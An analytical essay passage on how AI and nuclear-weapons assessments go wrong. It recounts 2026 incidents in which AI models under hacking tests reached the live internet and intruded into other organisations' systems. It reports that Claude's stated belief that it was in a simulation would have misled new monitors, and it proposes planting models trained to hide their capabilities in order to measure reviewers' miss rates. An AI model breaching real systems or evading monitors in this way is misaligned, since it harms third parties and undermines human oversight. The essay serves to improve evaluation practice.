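In 2026, several AI developers wrongly assumed that the models in their hacking tests could not reach real systems. Testers usually turn off a model's safeguards for such tests, so they need to be sure that this assumption is true. As far as is publicly known, none of these tests was classified, but classified hacking tests rely on the same assumption.

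OpenAI believed that it had isolated its models from the internet. But the test machines could still reach an internal store of software packages, which was online so that it could download new ones, and the models reached the internet through it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first unintended internet access to 26 May, during training. One internal team saw signs of it that month, but the leaders who responded to a related security problem in early July did not understand what was happening. Staff rebuilt the store and resumed the tests, and by 8 July the models were online again.

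Hugging Face, whose systems the models had entered, announced an intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring flagged suspicious activity on its own network three days later, and OpenAI connected the two on 20 July, almost eight weeks after the first unintended access. MacKenzie's trough describes this case fairly well, because a team close to the work had seen a reason for doubt that the decision-makers did not know about.

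OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to search its old test transcripts. The instructions for some of its hacking tests told Claude that it had no internet access. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Claude did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the tests. Neither company knew this. Claude entered the systems of three organizations. Two of them had not noticed, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third.

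Anthropic began its search on 23 July and had identified three incidents by the next day. Some of the evidence had been in its files since April, and the first search missed a fourth incident from January. Finding the error required no secret information or new method. Anthropic acknowledged that checking every route to the internet beforehand, or watching the logs as the tests ran, would have helped to expose it sooner.

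Anthropic also had to revise its first explanation. In July, it judged that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, because Claude had believed that the real systems were part of a simulation. In September, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based only on what Claude said it believed. Its staff had since rerun the models from points in the transcripts, changing the evidence the models saw, and concluded that Claude's reasoning had been biased toward treating the internet as simulated. They also found that one set of new monitors would have missed the most serious incident, because the model's stated reasoning led them to conclude that nothing real was at stake.

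Meta had a similar problem. *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), a Reuters story in The Star, quotes Meta's statement that a misconfiguration by Irregular had given a Meta model internet access, and that the model then exploited a flaw in another company's service. Two developers had relied on the same tester, which failed both, so hiring an outside tester had not given them independent protection from this kind of error.

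The UK AI Security Institute reported in August that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so this case, unlike the others, did not involve a mistaken belief that the model was isolated.

Google knew in July of three cases in which its Gemini model had entered real companies' systems, but it disclosed them only when the Wall Street Journal asked. Google said the cases did not warrant disclosure because the model had done no harm and had stopped each time it identified the company as real. The software developer Simon Willison (2026), who summarized the story on his blog, dated the disclosure to September and presumed that the newspaper had received a tip.

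These errors came to light partly because they affected people outside the companies. If the questions in a secret test of nuclear knowledge miss the steps that matter, the mistake won't affect outsiders in this way, so there will be no signs of it on other companies' servers.

### Why these cases give no failure rate

This list includes only errors that somebody found and published. It leaves out errors that nobody found, errors that an agency found and kept secret, and every assessment that was right. Outsiders seldom know the total number of assessments, which they would need to judge whether twelve known errors is alarming, as it would be among 60 assessments, or impressive, as it would be among 6,000.

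Even the 15 designs out of 41 are not an error rate, because Miller and colleagues were arguing that nuclear tests had been necessary and selected cases that supported this. Their list includes the W79, an artillery shell that Livermore knowingly fielded with less capability than the military had requested. The list also necessarily omits faults that tests and inspections missed.

JASON's reviewers of QMU had estimated that only about 2% of US nuclear tests surprised their planners. That is compatible with the figure of 15 out of 41, which counts designs rather than tests. According to Miller and colleagues, first tests had a high success rate because designers gave new devices generous margins, and the surprises tended to come later, when designers trimmed the margins or tested a weapon in extreme conditions. An agency could therefore truthfully publish a low rate of surprises even if a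 substantial share of its products had a serious fault.

### Planting faults

Somebody has to know the right answers in advance to measure how often reviewers are wrong. In 2015, ABC News reported that undercover US investigators had carried mock explosives or banned weapons past airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. The government could calculate that rate because it knew about all 70 attempts, including those the screeners missed.

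An office separate from the reviewers could plant dangerous AI models in the same way, after training them to hide what they can do. The reviewers would know that some models were planted but not which ones. If they passed 6 of 40 planted models over several years, the best estimate of their miss rate would be 15%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 6% to 30%. The office would need roughly four times as many planted models to halve the width of that interval.

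The office can also plant faults in the test environment. It could open a hidden route out of a supposedly sealed network, leading only to a server it controls, and record how long the testers take to notice. OpenAI and Anthropic would have learned something uncomfortable about their testing from this exercise, at very little cost.

Planted models are harder because a realistic one is dangerous in itself, and the office would have to guard it like any other weapons secret. The office could instead plant a harmless skill, such as breaking an invented code, but reviewers who catch that might still miss real weapons knowledge. Reviewers may also work harder when they suspect a plant, but this does no harm if any model might be one, because they will then work equally hard on all of them.

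The main limitation is that the office can plant only faults that somebody has imagined. Before Castle Bravo, nobody would have planted a mistake about the fuel, because the experts did not know they were making one. The same is true of the ageing effect that both laboratories underestimated. A good score on planted faults shows that reviewers catch known kinds of error, but the only way to learn about other kinds is to recheck old verdicts.

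### Opening old verdicts on a fixed date

Agencies could make this possible by setting a release date for each verdict when they issue it. They would seal the verdict with the reviewers' stated confidence, their reasons and any dissent. Recording dissent at the time matters because, decades later, a record with no dissent may mean that everyone agreed or that nobody wrote the objection down.

US rules automatically declassify many historically valuable records after 25 years unless officials exempt them. The rules do not cover secret data on nuclear weapons design, which a separate law protects. Twenty-five years is far too long for AI, so an agency might instead publish its verdicts on a model after three years and keep the test questions sealed for as long as they remain dangerous.

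Releasing the assessments would show what the reviewers believed, but someone would still have to check whether they were right. This is easier with models than with warheads, because an agency can keep an exact copy of a model and retest it. Suppose reviewers passed 40 models, each with 95% confidence. About two of those verdicts should be wrong. If retesting overturns eight, the reviewers were almost certainly overconfident, because independent verdicts that deserved 95% confidence would include eight or more errors less than once in 500 times.

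The retest should have two parts. Testers would first use only the tools available at the time of the original verdict, but with more time and effort. If the model crosses the threshold, the first reviewers missed something they could have found. Testers would then use current tools. If the model crosses the threshold only with those, the original verdict may have been right when the reviewers signed it, but it no longer holds.

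The agency must not choose which verdicts to open, or the public will again see a selected sample. If opening all of them is too expensive, an outside historian with clearance could draw some at random. If 30 verdicts were drawn from 300, and retests good enough to expose an error found none, that would support a claim that fewer than about 10% of the 300 were wrong. Deleted models cannot be retested, so an agency that wants to know its error rate in 2029 has to start keeping copies now.
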